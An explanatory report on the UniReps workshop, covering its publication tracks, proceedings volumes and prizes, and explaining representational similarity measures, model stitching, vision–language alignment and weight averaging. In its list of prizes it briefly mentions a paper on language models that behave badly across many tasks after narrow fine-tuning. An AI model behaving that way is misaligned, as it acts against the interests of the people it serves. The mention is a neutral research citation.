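# The UniReps workshop papers: the PMLR proceedings and the extended-abstract track

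## How UniReps selects and publishes papers

UniReps, short for Unifying Representations in Neural Models, is a one-day workshop at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. It has run three times, in December of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Attendees work in machine learning, neuroscience and cognitive science, and have observed that systems that learned separately, whether artificial networks or brains, often develop similar internal responses to the same inputs. On NeurIPS's *UniReps* page, the organisers ask when, how and why this happens. They also want to know how the similarity can be used. If two networks organise their inputs alike, an engineer may be able to merge them, or attach part of one to part of the other.

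### What a representation is

A representation is the pattern of internal activity that a network or brain produces for an input. In a simplified example, one layer of an image classifier has only two neurons. A photograph of a cat produces activity of 10 in the first neuron and 0 in the second, written (10, 0). A dog produces (10, 5) and a truck (0, 10). If we plot each pair as a point on a graph, the cat is 5 units from the dog and about 14 from the truck, so this layer puts the two animals close together.

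A second network, with a different training history, produces (6, 8) for the same cat, (2, 11) for the dog and (−8, 6) for the truck. The distances are the same as in the first network. The cat is 5 units from the dog and about 14 from the truck, and the dog is about 11 from the truck. The second set of points is the first set rotated by 53 degrees. In this sense the two representations are similar, even though no single neuron in one network corresponds to a neuron in the other. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and the match is never this close.

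How similar two representations seem depends on how much rotation and stretching one allows. Fumero, Dominé and colleagues (2023), in *Preface of UniReps*, single out the word "similar" for this reason, and give the example of two representations related by a linear transformation. A linear transformation may be a rotation, but it may also stretch some directions and squash others, so a researcher who accepts any linear transformation will find more similarity than one who accepts only rotations.

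Some researchers expect models to converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow and improve, a claim called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. In PMLR's *Proceedings of UniReps* (2026), Yoon, Kim and Yue write that vision models and language models trained separately may be moving towards one statistical model of reality. The hypothesis is about a trend across many models as they improve, so finding that two particular networks agree is much weaker evidence than would be needed to support it.

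### The two tracks

Authors can submit a full paper or an extended abstract. Under UniReps' 2025 *Call For Papers*, a full paper was meant to be a complete piece of work, with up to 9 pages of main text, excluding references and appendix. Extended abstracts could have up to 4 pages and were meant for early-stage results, negative findings and opinion pieces. Authors in either track could add one page for the final version. The organisers call the full-paper track archival, because its papers go into a published volume, and the extended-abstract track non-archival.

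Full papers at UniReps can be up to nine pages long, the same limit as at the main NeurIPS conference. Submissions closed on 29 August 2025, a week after the original deadline, and the organisers promised decisions within 24 days, by 22 September.

Submissions in both tracks were anonymous. At the workshop, all accepted authors present in the same poster session, and the organisers choose spotlight talks from all submissions. Each track has a best paper and an honourable mention. In 2025 these prizes came with free student registration for NeurIPS.

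The first edition, in 2023, already had both tracks. Fumero and colleagues record that the organisers required novel and unpublished results in each, so the extended-abstract track was not originally open to work already published elsewhere. By 2025 the programme also included such work. UniReps (2025) counted 7 blog posts and 15 "conference-to-workshop posters", which, judging by their name, are conference papers that their authors also present at the workshop.

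UniReps has a separate track for blog posts, which can be early results, tutorials or opinion pieces. It sends submissions to peer reviewers and publishes the accepted posts on its website. Their authors can also bring a poster to the workshop. Submission is open all year, but the deadline for the 2025 poster session was the end of October.

In the 2025 call, the organisers promise reviewers a light load and state that no reviewer in the previous two years had more than two papers, with at most one full paper among them. Their own figures for 2023 do not support this. Fumero and colleagues count 156 reviewers and 474 reviews for that year, which is about three each. The 2025 figures are more consistent with the limit, as 281 committee members wrote 521 reviews, a little under two each.

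### What archival status means for an author

Full papers appear in Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), an open-access series for conference and workshop papers. PMLR also publishes the proceedings of ICML, one of the field's main conferences, so publication in the series does not by itself show how selective a venue was. According to PMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, workshop organisers propose a volume, and the series editors judge the subject matter, the perceived quality of the workshop and the organisers' track record. The editors expect peer review but leave its form to the organisers. Each author signs a permission to publish, and the paper gets a permanent web address.

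Authors keep their copyright under PMLR's terms, but the next venue's rules can stop them from submitting the work again. NeurIPS (2026) tells authors in its main conference handbook that reviewers will treat any other archival submission with overlapping authorship as prior work. If publishing one paper would make the other "too incremental", NeurIPS may reject it. Submissions to non-archival workshops are exempt. If a reviewer recognises a paper from a workshop, the work is still allowed, but the reviewer should not mention the workshop version because that could reveal who the authors are.

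An author with a UniReps full paper can still submit to NeurIPS, but it must be a second paper with enough new material. An author with an extended abstract can expand the same idea, keep the same central result, and submit the paper as new.

The 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had a similar rule. It barred submissions substantially similar to published or accepted work, but exempted work from workshops, which it defined as venues without publication proceedings. UniReps doesn't fit that definition neatly, because it has proceedings for full papers but not for extended abstracts. The sensible reading is that the exemption covers only the extended abstracts.

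The proceedings track is the better choice for a finished result that will not develop much further, because it gives the author a citable publication. It can be a poor choice for a promising first experiment, because the idea will no longer be new when the author has a stronger version.

### Three volumes

The paper counts below come from the contents pages of PMLR's *Proceedings of UniReps* for 2023 and 2024 and its *UniReps* for 2025, and exclude each volume's preface. The other figures come from the organisers, including those that UniReps (2024) gave after the second edition.

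| Edition | PMLR volume | Date and place | Papers | Submissions, all tracks | Reviewers or committee members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 243 | 15 December, New Orleans | 24 | no figure | 156 |
| 2024 | 285 | 14 December, Vancouver | 24 | 106 | 181 |
| 2025 | 322 | 6 December, San Diego | 30 | 205 | 281 |

The organisers report 25 proceedings papers for 2024, but the contents page lists 24; counting the preface would make 25. Submissions nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the volume grew by six papers. Most accepted work is now outside the volume, with 88 extended abstracts accepted in 2025, almost three for every full paper. The organisers do not divide the 205 submissions by track, so neither track's acceptance rate can be calculated. The 30 proceedings papers are about one in seven of all submissions, including those to the extended-abstract track.

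The volumes also cover far more than the workshop's central question. Of the 30 papers in the 2025 volume, about ten address how the representations of separate systems compare, or how to connect or combine separate models. (This report's count is based mostly on titles, and several papers could be classified differently.) Three of the ten are about merging networks, and three compare models with brains, including one that uses the visual cortex of mice. The other four cover stitching, the reuse of pre-trained models, the alignment of vision models with language models, and superposition, in which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons.

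Another eleven papers are applications. Four are about generating images, including one on producing legible lettering in them. Four more are about retrieving products in online shops, document pages, or background material for a model's answers. The other three are about improving image captions, analysing tissue samples, and matching people with work on the labour marketplace Upwork. In the Upwork paper, Sacha and colleagues combine a language model with a network that processes graphs, and train the combination to make better recommendations. This can reasonably be called unifying representations in a broad sense, but it has little to do with whether two networks develop similar representations without being trained to.

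The last nine mostly study how one kind of network works or learns, without comparing two systems. They include a probabilistic account of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and a method for building symmetries into a network. A paper by Vystrčilová and colleagues is harder to classify. They trained networks to predict how cells in the marmoset retina respond to films, then searched for images that would suppress the predicted response. They used the network as a stand-in for the retina to suggest experiments, and the similarity between the two was a means to that end.

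The organisers invite this breadth. They list twelve topics in their call for papers, including multimodal learning and mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer what goes on inside a network), and describe the list as incomplete. A paper that appeared at UniReps may therefore have no bearing on convergence.

### The prizes

The prizes in the proceedings track stay much closer to the central question. In 2024 the best paper was *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, by Sarah Harvey, David Lipshutz and Alex Williams. The honourable mention went to Williams's solo paper on the equivalence of three common methods of comparing representations. Both papers are about similarity measures, which quantify how alike two representations are. Williams became one of the editors of the 2025 volume.

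The 2025 jury gave the main prize to Su Hyeong Lee and Richard Ngo for *On Defining Neural Averaging*, a paper on merging. André Longon, David Klindt and Meenakshi Khosla received the honourable mention for *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, a paper on measuring similarity.

Among the extended abstracts the winners are more varied:

- **Best extended abstract, 2024:** *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, in which Emily Cheng and Richard Antonello use brain scans to study language models.
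- **Honourable mention, 2024:** Chenyu Wang, Sharut Gupta and colleagues, *An Information Criterion for Controlled Disentanglement of Multimodal Data*.
- **Best extended abstract, 2025:** Yipeng Zhang, Hafez Ghaemi, Jungyoon Lee and Laurent Charlin, *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance*.
- **Honourable mention, 2025:** Eric Zhang, Daniel Aarao Reis Arturi and colleagues, *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, on models that behave badly across many tasks after narrow fine-tuning.

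The organisers also reward reviewers: Abhi Kamboj in 2024, and Zedong Wang and Artem Kirsanov in 2025.

Lee and Ngo's paper won one of the two best-paper prizes in 2025 and appears on pages 30 to 44 of volume 322, so a NeurIPS reviewer would have to count it as prior work against a follow-up from the same authors. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* won the other prize but is not in the volume. Under the NeurIPS rule, Yipeng Zhang and colleagues were therefore free to develop it into a full conference paper with the same title and main result.

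### The series in 2026

PMLR published the third volume on 27 February 2026, almost three months after the workshop. On 25 May the organisers announced plans for another edition at NeurIPS 2026 and asked for reviewers (UniReps, *Call for Program Committee*, 2026). They also run an online talk series with ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. UniReps lists sessions in February, April and June 2026.

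On 10 August, NeurIPS (2026) announced that it had accepted 102 of 477 workshop proposals, for sites in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta between 11 and 13 December. UniReps is not on the preliminary list of accepted workshops. The similarly named NeurReps is on the list, but it is a separate series about symmetry and geometry in neural representations. NeurIPS named only the workshops it accepted, so the list does not show whether the UniReps organisers submitted a proposal in the end.

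## Measuring whether two networks represent the same things

Researchers have proposed more than thirty similarity measures, and they can give very different scores to the same pair of networks. Any claim that two models have converged depends on what a high or low score means, so several UniReps papers study the measures themselves.

### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is one of the most popular measures. To compute it, a researcher gives networks A and B the same inputs and records A's responses in a table X and B's in a table Y. Each table has a row for every input and a column for every neuron. The researcher then centres each column by subtracting that neuron's average response. The simplest version, linear CKA, is:

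CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The raised T swaps a table's rows and columns. XᵀY has one entry for each pair of a neuron in A and a neuron in B, and the entry is far from zero if the two neurons' responses rise and fall together or move in opposite directions. The double bars stand for the size of a table, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The bottom of the fraction pairs each network with itself, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

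Suppose four inputs produce the responses (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in A's two neurons. On a graph these are the corners of a square. B's responses form the same square rotated by 45 degrees, with corners at (0, 1.41), (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41). Each of the four entries of XᵀY is 2.83 or −2.83, and the sum of the squared entries is 32. XᵀX and YᵀY each have size 5.66, and the product of these sizes is 32, so CKA is exactly 1.

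The same happens with any rotation. The reason is easier to see in an equivalent formula that compares inputs instead of neurons. For each pair of inputs, we multiply the network's two responses neuron by neuron and add up the products. These sums are the entries of the network's kernel matrix, K. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity of the two networks' kernel matrices, which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the matrices' norms. Rotating a network's responses doesn't change K, so it doesn't change CKA. Uniform scaling doesn't change CKA either, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Uneven stretching can change it. If we triple the responses of only one of A's neurons, CKA between the stretched and original versions is 0.78.

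CKA can also be too high when there are few inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes a corrected version in which a score near zero means the networks agree no more than they would by chance.

### How the three common methods are related

Neuroscientists more often use representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each network, they make a table of the distances between its responses to every pair of inputs, then compare the two tables. RSA and CKA usually give different numbers, but *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) showed that they are largely equivalent once RSA includes a centring step.

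The algebra is short if the distances are squared. The squared distance between inputs i and j is:

D(i, j) = K(i, i) + K(j, j) − 2K(i, j)

Centring D means subtracting each row's average and each column's average, then adding back the overall average. This removes K(i, i), which is constant along row i, and K(j, j), which is constant down column j. If the responses are centred, K is already centred, so −2K remains. The factor of −2 appears in both networks' tables and cancels out of the cosine similarity, so the result is linear CKA.

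Leaving out the centring can make unrelated networks look alike. Suppose three inputs produce responses of 1, 0 and −1 in one network, and 1, −2 and 1 in another. The responses are uncorrelated, and CKA is 0. The squared distances are 1, 1 and 4 in the first network and 9, 9 and 0 in the second, which gives an uncentred RSA score of one third. Williams (2025) notes in a shorter version of the paper, *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, that no arrangement of three points in two dimensions can score lower. Williams leaves open whether centring is always desirable. The result doesn't cover versions of RSA that compare the rank order of distances, which are common.

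Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of A's neurons and a weighted sum of B's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with those already found. Researchers often use the average of the squared correlations as a score. Linear CKA gives the same score when the networks have the same number of neurons and each network's responses are first whitened. Whitening rotates and rescales the responses until all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated.

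Whitening undoes any uneven stretching, so CCA gives the original square and its stretched version a score of 1. Whitening also enlarges very weak signals, which may be noise, until they count as much as strong ones.

### What a score implies about readouts

Two networks can perform the same task with different representational geometry. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, found that networks with different architectures performed the same tasks in similar ways, but CKA grouped the networks by architecture. It is therefore unclear whether a geometric score is related to function.

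Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, found a link through linear readouts. A linear readout gives each neuron a weight and adds up the weighted responses, much as a single neuron in the next layer might. Take a task with one target number for each of M inputs, and write the targets as a list z. Harvey and colleagues choose weights that make the readout line up with z, with a penalty of strength b on large weights. The best weights for network A are:

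w = Xᵀz / (Mb)

The readout is Xw = XXᵀz / (Mb). XXᵀ is A's kernel matrix, K_A, so the readout is K_A z up to a constant factor, and B's best readout is likewise K_B z. Multiplying the two readouts input by input and summing the products gives zᵀK_A K_B z, which measures how well they agree on this task.

Over many random tasks whose targets have equal variance and are uncorrelated across inputs, the cross terms between different targets average to zero. This leaves the sum of the products of matching entries in K_A and K_B, which is the numerator of CKA. Normalizing by each network's agreement with itself gives CKA exactly. The same derivation gives CCA if the penalty is on the readout's activity instead of its weights.

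CKA is therefore the average agreement between the two networks' best linear readouts. The readouts may agree even if both are equally bad at the task. The average can also be high when one network's readouts fail completely on a task that the other's can do. Suppose A responds to four inputs with (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), while B has the same first neuron and a second neuron that never responds. CKA is above 0.9999, but no readout of B can do a task that depends on A's second neuron. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the best and worst agreement over all tasks, which would reveal this kind of failure.

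The random targets are unrealistic too, since most real tasks give similar inputs similar answers. The result also does not cover nonlinear readouts, although the later layers of a network are nonlinear. Model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, tests more directly whether one network can use another's representation.

### Comparing single neurons

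In the rotated square, every linear readout available from A is also available from B, but the neurons are different. A's first neuron responds positively to the first two inputs and negatively to the others, while B's responds only to the second and third. If we pair each neuron in A with a different neuron in B, the best pairing has an average correlation of only 0.71.

Neurons cannot be paired one to one when the networks differ in size. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, instead treat the comparison as a transport problem. Each of A's neurons holds an equal share of one unit of material, and each of B's neurons must receive an equal share. A neuron may divide its share among several partners. The best matching minimizes the total squared distance between matched neurons' responses, weighted by the amount of material moved between them. The soft matching distance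 is the square root of this minimum. Khosla and Williams also define a correlation score from the same matching, which for networks of equal size is the average correlation under the best pairing.

The three scores below compare the original square with altered versions of itself.

| Change to the original network | CKA | CCA | Soft matching correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two neurons | 1 | 1 | 1 |
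| Rotate by 45 degrees | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Triple one neuron's responses | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |

Khosla and Williams show why it is misleading to simply match every neuron to its closest partner, even if several neurons share one partner. If a large network contains copies of all the neurons in two small networks that have nothing in common, each small network matches the large one perfectly under this method. Soft matching gives each a score of 0.5 against the large network.

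A measure that depends on single neurons is only useful if separate training runs produce similar neurons. To test this, Khosla and Williams took pairs of trained image classifiers and gradually rotated one network's responses away from its own neurons. The soft matching score fell steadily with rotation, even when the two networks had different architectures or training datasets. If the choice of neurons were arbitrary, rotation would have made no difference. Neurons therefore match across networks better than chance, though they are far from identical.

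### Superposition

A neuron may respond to both cats and cars. Under the superposition hypothesis, this happens because features outnumber neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. Two networks could then represent the same features but combine them differently in their neurons. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, argue that this difference lowers the networks' similarity scores.

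Their theory treats each neuron's response as a weighted sum of features. If one network has a neuron for cats alone, and the closest neuron in the other network mixes cats equally with two unrelated features, the correlation between them is 1/√3, or about 0.58. With n equally weighted features in the mixture, it is 1/√n. But if only a few features are active for any one input, and the mixing keeps different combinations distinguishable, an exact recovery method will find the same features in both networks, and the matching score will be 1.

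Researchers try to recover the features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reproduce a layer's activity after passing it through a wider layer in which only a few units can be active at once. Longon and colleagues keep the k most active units and set the rest to zero. Researchers hope that each unit in the wider layer will stand for one feature.

Longon and colleagues first tried this on toy models, where they knew the true features. Each network had to compress 64 features, each active 10% of the time, into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They trained two networks of each size from different random starting points. Almost no neuron had a partner with a correlation above 0.5, so the pairs did arrange their shared features differently. Replacing the neurons with the autoencoders' units raised the soft matching score sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, and in the larger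 ones it approached 1. It lowered the score for the networks with 8 neurons, probably because these shared few features.

The results for real vision networks are more mixed. Longon and colleagues compared pairs of convolutional ResNet50s and pairs of vision transformers. The soft matching score rose in the deep layer of both architectures. In an intermediate layer, it rose for the transformers but fell for the ResNet50s. Longon and colleagues suggest that earlier layers have simpler features with less superposition, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefits.

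They also tested linear regression, which predicts one network's neurons from the other's. Predictions generally improved when they disentangled only the network they were predicting from. Disentangling both networks usually gave worse scores than using the original neurons, which they attribute to the combined errors of two autoencoders. In an encoding model, which predicts recorded brain activity from a network's representations, disentangling improved predictions for one person's visual cortex by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer. Three other people showed similar patterns.

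A sparse autoencoder has many more units than the original layer, which might by itself raise the scores, especially in regression, where extra units mean extra predictors. To control for this, Longon and colleagues used untrained autoencoders of the same size and sparsity. Scores also fell in some cases even though the code was larger, which is further evidence against a pure size effect. But untrained autoencoders cannot rule out an effect of training, because two autoencoders trained on the same images could pick up the same regularities and so create some of the similarity. Longon and colleagues accept that the autoencoder may be constructing new representations. The best evidence for hidden similarity comes from the toy models, where the autoencoders' units matched the true features better than the neurons did. Hidden similarity is a plausible but not established explanation for the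 higher scores in real networks and brains.

The problem extends to CKA. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 paper by several of the same authors, derives how much superposition lowers the score. If two networks each pack the same 1,000 features into 100 neurons, with independent random mixing, the formula gives an expected CKA of about 0.09. Two networks that share only some of their features can score higher than two that share all of them, if the second pair is more heavily compressed.

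This is compatible with Harvey and colleagues' result, because recovering features from superposition takes a nonlinear method. A low CKA can therefore be accurate about linear readouts but misleading about which features the networks share. Liu and colleagues point out that independent random mixing is the worst case. Real networks are probably less extreme, since Khosla and Williams found that single neurons match better than chance.

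### From vision networks to language models

In 2023, Max Klabunde and colleagues applied similarity measures to language models in a UniReps extended abstract, *Towards measuring representational similarity of large language models*. They used commonsense-reasoning and code-generation inputs, found differences between models, and warned that the scores were hard to interpret. That warning still applies, though the abstract is now mainly of historical interest.

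Wu and Khosla (October 2026) compared 16 models, from GPT-2 to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*. They used a form of RSA based on rank order, so Williams's equivalence with CKA doesn't strictly apply. The average score was about 0.53 across all pairs of sentences from web text, but about 0.10 when they counted only pairs that were close together in at least one of the two models, with neighbourhoods of 0.5% of the sentences. The models broadly agree on which sentences are far apart, but much less on the order of nearby ones.

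Some of that gap may be noise, because close pairs differ little in distance and small errors can easily change their order. Wu and Khosla show with simulated data that their method can also produce the opposite pattern, so the gap is not built into the definition. The simulations don't rule out noise, however.

They also changed the sentences given to one model while the other model received the originals. Paraphrasing lowered the score from 0.47 to 0.44, and scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22. Swapping who did what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", made almost no difference. Changing the logic of a sentence, such as by replacing "nobody" with "a person", lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.18. That comparison is not entirely fair, because the logical change replaces a word while the swap keeps the same words. Wu and Khosla reply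 that the effect of logic grows in deeper layers, which suggests that vocabulary is not the whole explanation.

Even lists of made-up words gave a score of 0.31 when both models received them. Two models can therefore get a moderate score without representing meaning in the same way, so such a score is weaker evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

Gröger and colleagues tested whether agreement grows as models improve. After they corrected for network width and the choice of layers, the trend largely disappeared for overall similarity but remained for agreement on which inputs are neighbours. Local agreement may therefore be rising with capability, even though it is still low in Wu and Khosla's models.

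## Connecting and merging separately trained networks

Similarity scores do not show whether one network could use another's activity. To find out, researchers join parts of separately trained networks, learn maps between their representations, or combine their weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

### Stitching

To stitch network A's early layers to network B's late layers, a researcher freezes both networks and trains only a small adapter between them, until B's late layers give the right answers for images fed into A. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), measured success by the stitching penalty, the stitched network's error minus B's own error. They kept their adapters very simple so that the adapters could align the two representations but not improve on them. If B's representation is a rotated copy of A's, a linear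 adapter can perform the rotation and the penalty is zero.

In *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, Traft (2026) investigated how different two layers can be and still work together. The paper covers joins from very low layers to very high ones, and joins between architectures, such as from ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer. The layers of these two networks often have different shapes. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, ResNet-50's second stage produces a 28 by 28 grid with 512 numbers at each position, while Swin-Tiny's third stage works on a 14 by 14 grid with 384 at each.

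Traft made three changes to the usual method. Interpolation resizes the grid by computing each new position from the old positions around it. The adapters are nonlinear, so they can bend a representation as well as rotate and stretch it. They also have a bottleneck, a narrow middle layer that reduces computation. In the example above, a linear adapter from 512 numbers to 384 needs 196,608 weights, while an adapter with a bottleneck of 64 units needs 57,344.

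With these changes, the lower layers of ResNet-50 and the upper layers of Swin-Tiny together classified ImageNet photographs almost as accurately as the original networks. This is useful for building new networks from parts of old ones, which is Traft's intended application. It is much weaker evidence that the two networks represent images alike, because a nonlinear adapter can do much of the processing itself. When it connects a very low layer to a very high one, it may be replacing the layers in between.

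Even simpler adapters can give misleading results. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small ResNets could reach high accuracy when A's layer came much later in its network than B's layer did in its own. They suspect that the adapter produces activity that differs from what B normally receives but leads to similar results. Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched clustered random noise into networks trained on ImageNet. If each cluster stands for one class, the adapter only has to map it to some pattern that B's late layers assign to that class. As *Model Alignment Search* (2025) points out, a small set of suitable patterns is enough, so a successful map need not mean that the two networks do the task in the same way.

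A sensible control is to train the same adapter on an untrained network's lower layers, which Bansal and colleagues included for reference. If the penalty is nearly as small as before, the adapter is responsible for the small penalty. This check has become more important as researchers stitch more varied models. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study large vision models with different training data and objectives, and also control for the adapter's capacity.

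### Aligning vision models with language models

Latent-space alignment also involves a map between two representations, but its aim is to bring matching inputs to the same place. In *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces* (2023), presented at the first UniReps, Zorah Lähner and Michael Moeller computed the map directly from pairs of representations of the same inputs. They found that a general linear map worked better than one that had to preserve distances.

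More recent work suggests that the best map depends on its use. In *Multi-way Representation Alignment*, Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026) rotate each model's representation into one shared space, so ten models need 10 maps instead of 90 for all ordered pairs. Rotation preserves distances within each model, which suits stitching, but maps that reshape the representations are usually better at finding an item's counterpart in another model. They therefore add a small nonlinear correction after the rotation. They also found that stitching accuracy between two poorly matched models rose as they added more ordinary models to the shared space.

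Vision models and language models are a harder case because they never receive the same inputs, so researchers use images and their captions as matching pairs. In *Escaping Plato's Cave*, Yoon, Yue and Kim (2025) first measured how well separately trained models already agreed, using CKA and three other measures. Images scored higher with their own captions than with unrelated ones. But captions with one wrong detail, such as "a brown dog chasing a blue ball" when the ball was red, scored almost as high as the correct ones. The agreement that arises unaided is therefore coarse, as far as these measures can detect.

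Yoon and colleagues then align the models' representations in finer detail. Both models stay frozen, and each gets an autoencoder, which compresses the model's representation to 256 numbers and then reconstructs the original. They train the two autoencoders together to reconstruct accurately and to bring an image's compressed representation close to that of its caption, reducing the weight on reconstruction as training proceeds.

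Their version of the alignment objective, called Spread loss, has two equally weighted parts for matching an image to text. One part pulls the correct caption and the nearly correct one towards the image, and pushes unrelated captions away. The other part separates the correct caption from the nearly correct one. If the image's similarity to these is s₁ and s₂, the second part is −log p, where:

p = exp(s₁/0.07) / [exp(s₁/0.07) + exp(s₂/0.07)]

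With similarities of 0.80 and 0.73, p is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Widening the gap from 0.07 to 0.14 raises p to 0.88 and lowers the loss to 0.13. A small difference in similarity therefore gives a clear training signal.

In this test, a model chooses between a correct caption and a nearly correct one, so guessing scores 50%. The wrong caption replaces a detail, adds one, or swaps two. These are the results for the language model Gemma2 (2B) and the vision model DINOv2. CLIP-type models, which learn from images and captions together, are included for comparison.

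| Method | Replace | Add | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders, ordinary contrastive loss | 65.1% | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Autoencoders, contrastive loss with nearly correct captions | 86.3% | 96.9% | 74.5% |
| Autoencoders, Spread loss | 88.0% | 95.7% | 80.2% |
| Autoencoders, Spread loss without reconstruction | 83.1% | 92.5% | 74.5% |
| Linear map, Spread loss | 86.0% | 91.9% | 63.3% |
| Best pretrained CLIP-type model | 85.0% | 86.6% | 71.0% |
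| CLIP fine-tuned on the same data | 74.6% | 92.7% | 67.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from including nearly correct captions in training. Spread loss clearly improves results on swaps but is slightly worse here on additions. The autoencoders also help most on swaps, since a linear map does nearly as well on replacements.

In the published abstract, Yoon and colleagues report error reductions of up to 10% absolute and 80% relative. The relative figure is large because few errors remain. For example, the best of their smaller model pairs has an error rate of 1.6% on added details, against 7.3% for fine-tuned CLIP. That is a 79% relative reduction but an absolute reduction of less than 6 points. The comparison with pretrained CLIP also favours the autoencoders because they trained on the same kind of trick captions that appear in the test.

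Training on such captions creates another risk. If the wrong captions have recognisable wording, the text autoencoder could learn to reject them without using the image. Yoon and colleagues also used Winoground, a benchmark where this shortcut wouldn't work because the model must choose between two images for a fixed caption. They report that Spread loss again performed best.

They found no consistent benefit from larger models, though their own figures slightly favour scale. With Spread loss, the larger pairs did better in eight of nine comparisons, by up to 7 points. But the vision model grew along with the language model, so the gain can't be credited to either, and the datasets had only 200 to 1,000 image–text pairs, so some of these differences may be noise.

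Yoon and colleagues conclude that alignment after training reveals a "Platonic representation", but their experiment supports the weaker claim that frozen vision and language models contain enough related information for a trained map to match them in detail. The map learns what to match from labelled pairs. Convergence in the sense of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis would have to exist before this training, when their measures could barely tell a correct caption from a nearly correct one.

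Unaided agreement may also depend more on what a model learns from than on its size. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a 109-million-parameter text model trained on the text accompanying 940 million web images. It learned by predicting representations, whereas a language model predicts words. Its alignment score with vision models was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times as large. The small model never trained on the images, but its training text was written to accompany them, which is an obvious advantage.

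Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that agreement between models, even with much higher scores, wouldn't establish what the models represent. They use an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state usually occurs when there is a dog, but also when a horse appears in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "dog or horse in poor light" and always be correct. Correlation can't show which is right, even if two models share the state, errors included, and get a perfect similarity score.

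This is a strong objection to the claim that models are converging on reality itself. Landau and Keren acknowledge that it has less force against the weaker claim that models are converging on similar statistics. They suggest studying how later parts of a model use a representation to perform a task. Stitching comes close to this, though Smith and colleagues' noise experiment shows that a later layer can use activity with no meaningful content.

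### Averaging weights

Merging goes further than stitching or alignment by combining the weights of several networks into a single network. The simplest method is to average each weight across the models, and researchers call the result a model soup. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman and colleagues averaged models they had fine-tuned with different settings. A soup takes no more compute to run than one model, whereas running every model and combining the answers takes more compute with each extra model.

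Averaging models' weights works best when the models start from the same pretrained network. Two networks trained from scratch may have the same neurons in a different order. They can behave identically, but averaging their weights would mix unrelated neurons, and the resulting network could perform poorly.

Lee and Ngo (2025), in *On Defining Neural Averaging*, show that a simple training process also produces a soup. Suppose three models have the values 2, 4 and 9 for one weight. We start at 2, move half of the way to 4, which gives 3, and then move a third of the way to 9, which gives 5, the average of the three values. Each move is a step of gradient descent, the standard training method, on the loss ½(w − x)², where w is the current value and x is the next model's value. The gradient is w − x.

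Lee and Ngo call these differences pseudogradients because they take the place of gradients computed from data. By treating merging as training, they can use other training methods. They start from the soup, go through the models repeatedly, and use optimizers such as AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight according to earlier steps. They argue that this should work better than plain averaging when some models' weights are far from the rest.

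They tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. For each experiment they fine-tuned 30 vision transformers from a pretrained model, withholding some classes from each. A model fine-tuned on only three classes can't get much more than 30% accuracy on all ten, but the withheld classes differ between models, so together they cover all ten.

| Classes each model saw | Best single model | Soup | AdamW merge |
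|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 88.0% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 49.7% | 96.6% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 39.8% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| 3 | 29.9% | 84.8% | 88.3% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 61.2% | 66.2% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 21.8% | 23.2% |

The soup accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Each model in the second row is missing half the classes, but plain averaging still reaches 96.6%. AdamW adds most when each model saw two or three classes. The figures are for the best merged model from many settings, so the smallest margins may come from that selection. In practice the method also needs some data, since Lee and Ngo used accuracy on held-out images to choose and order the models.

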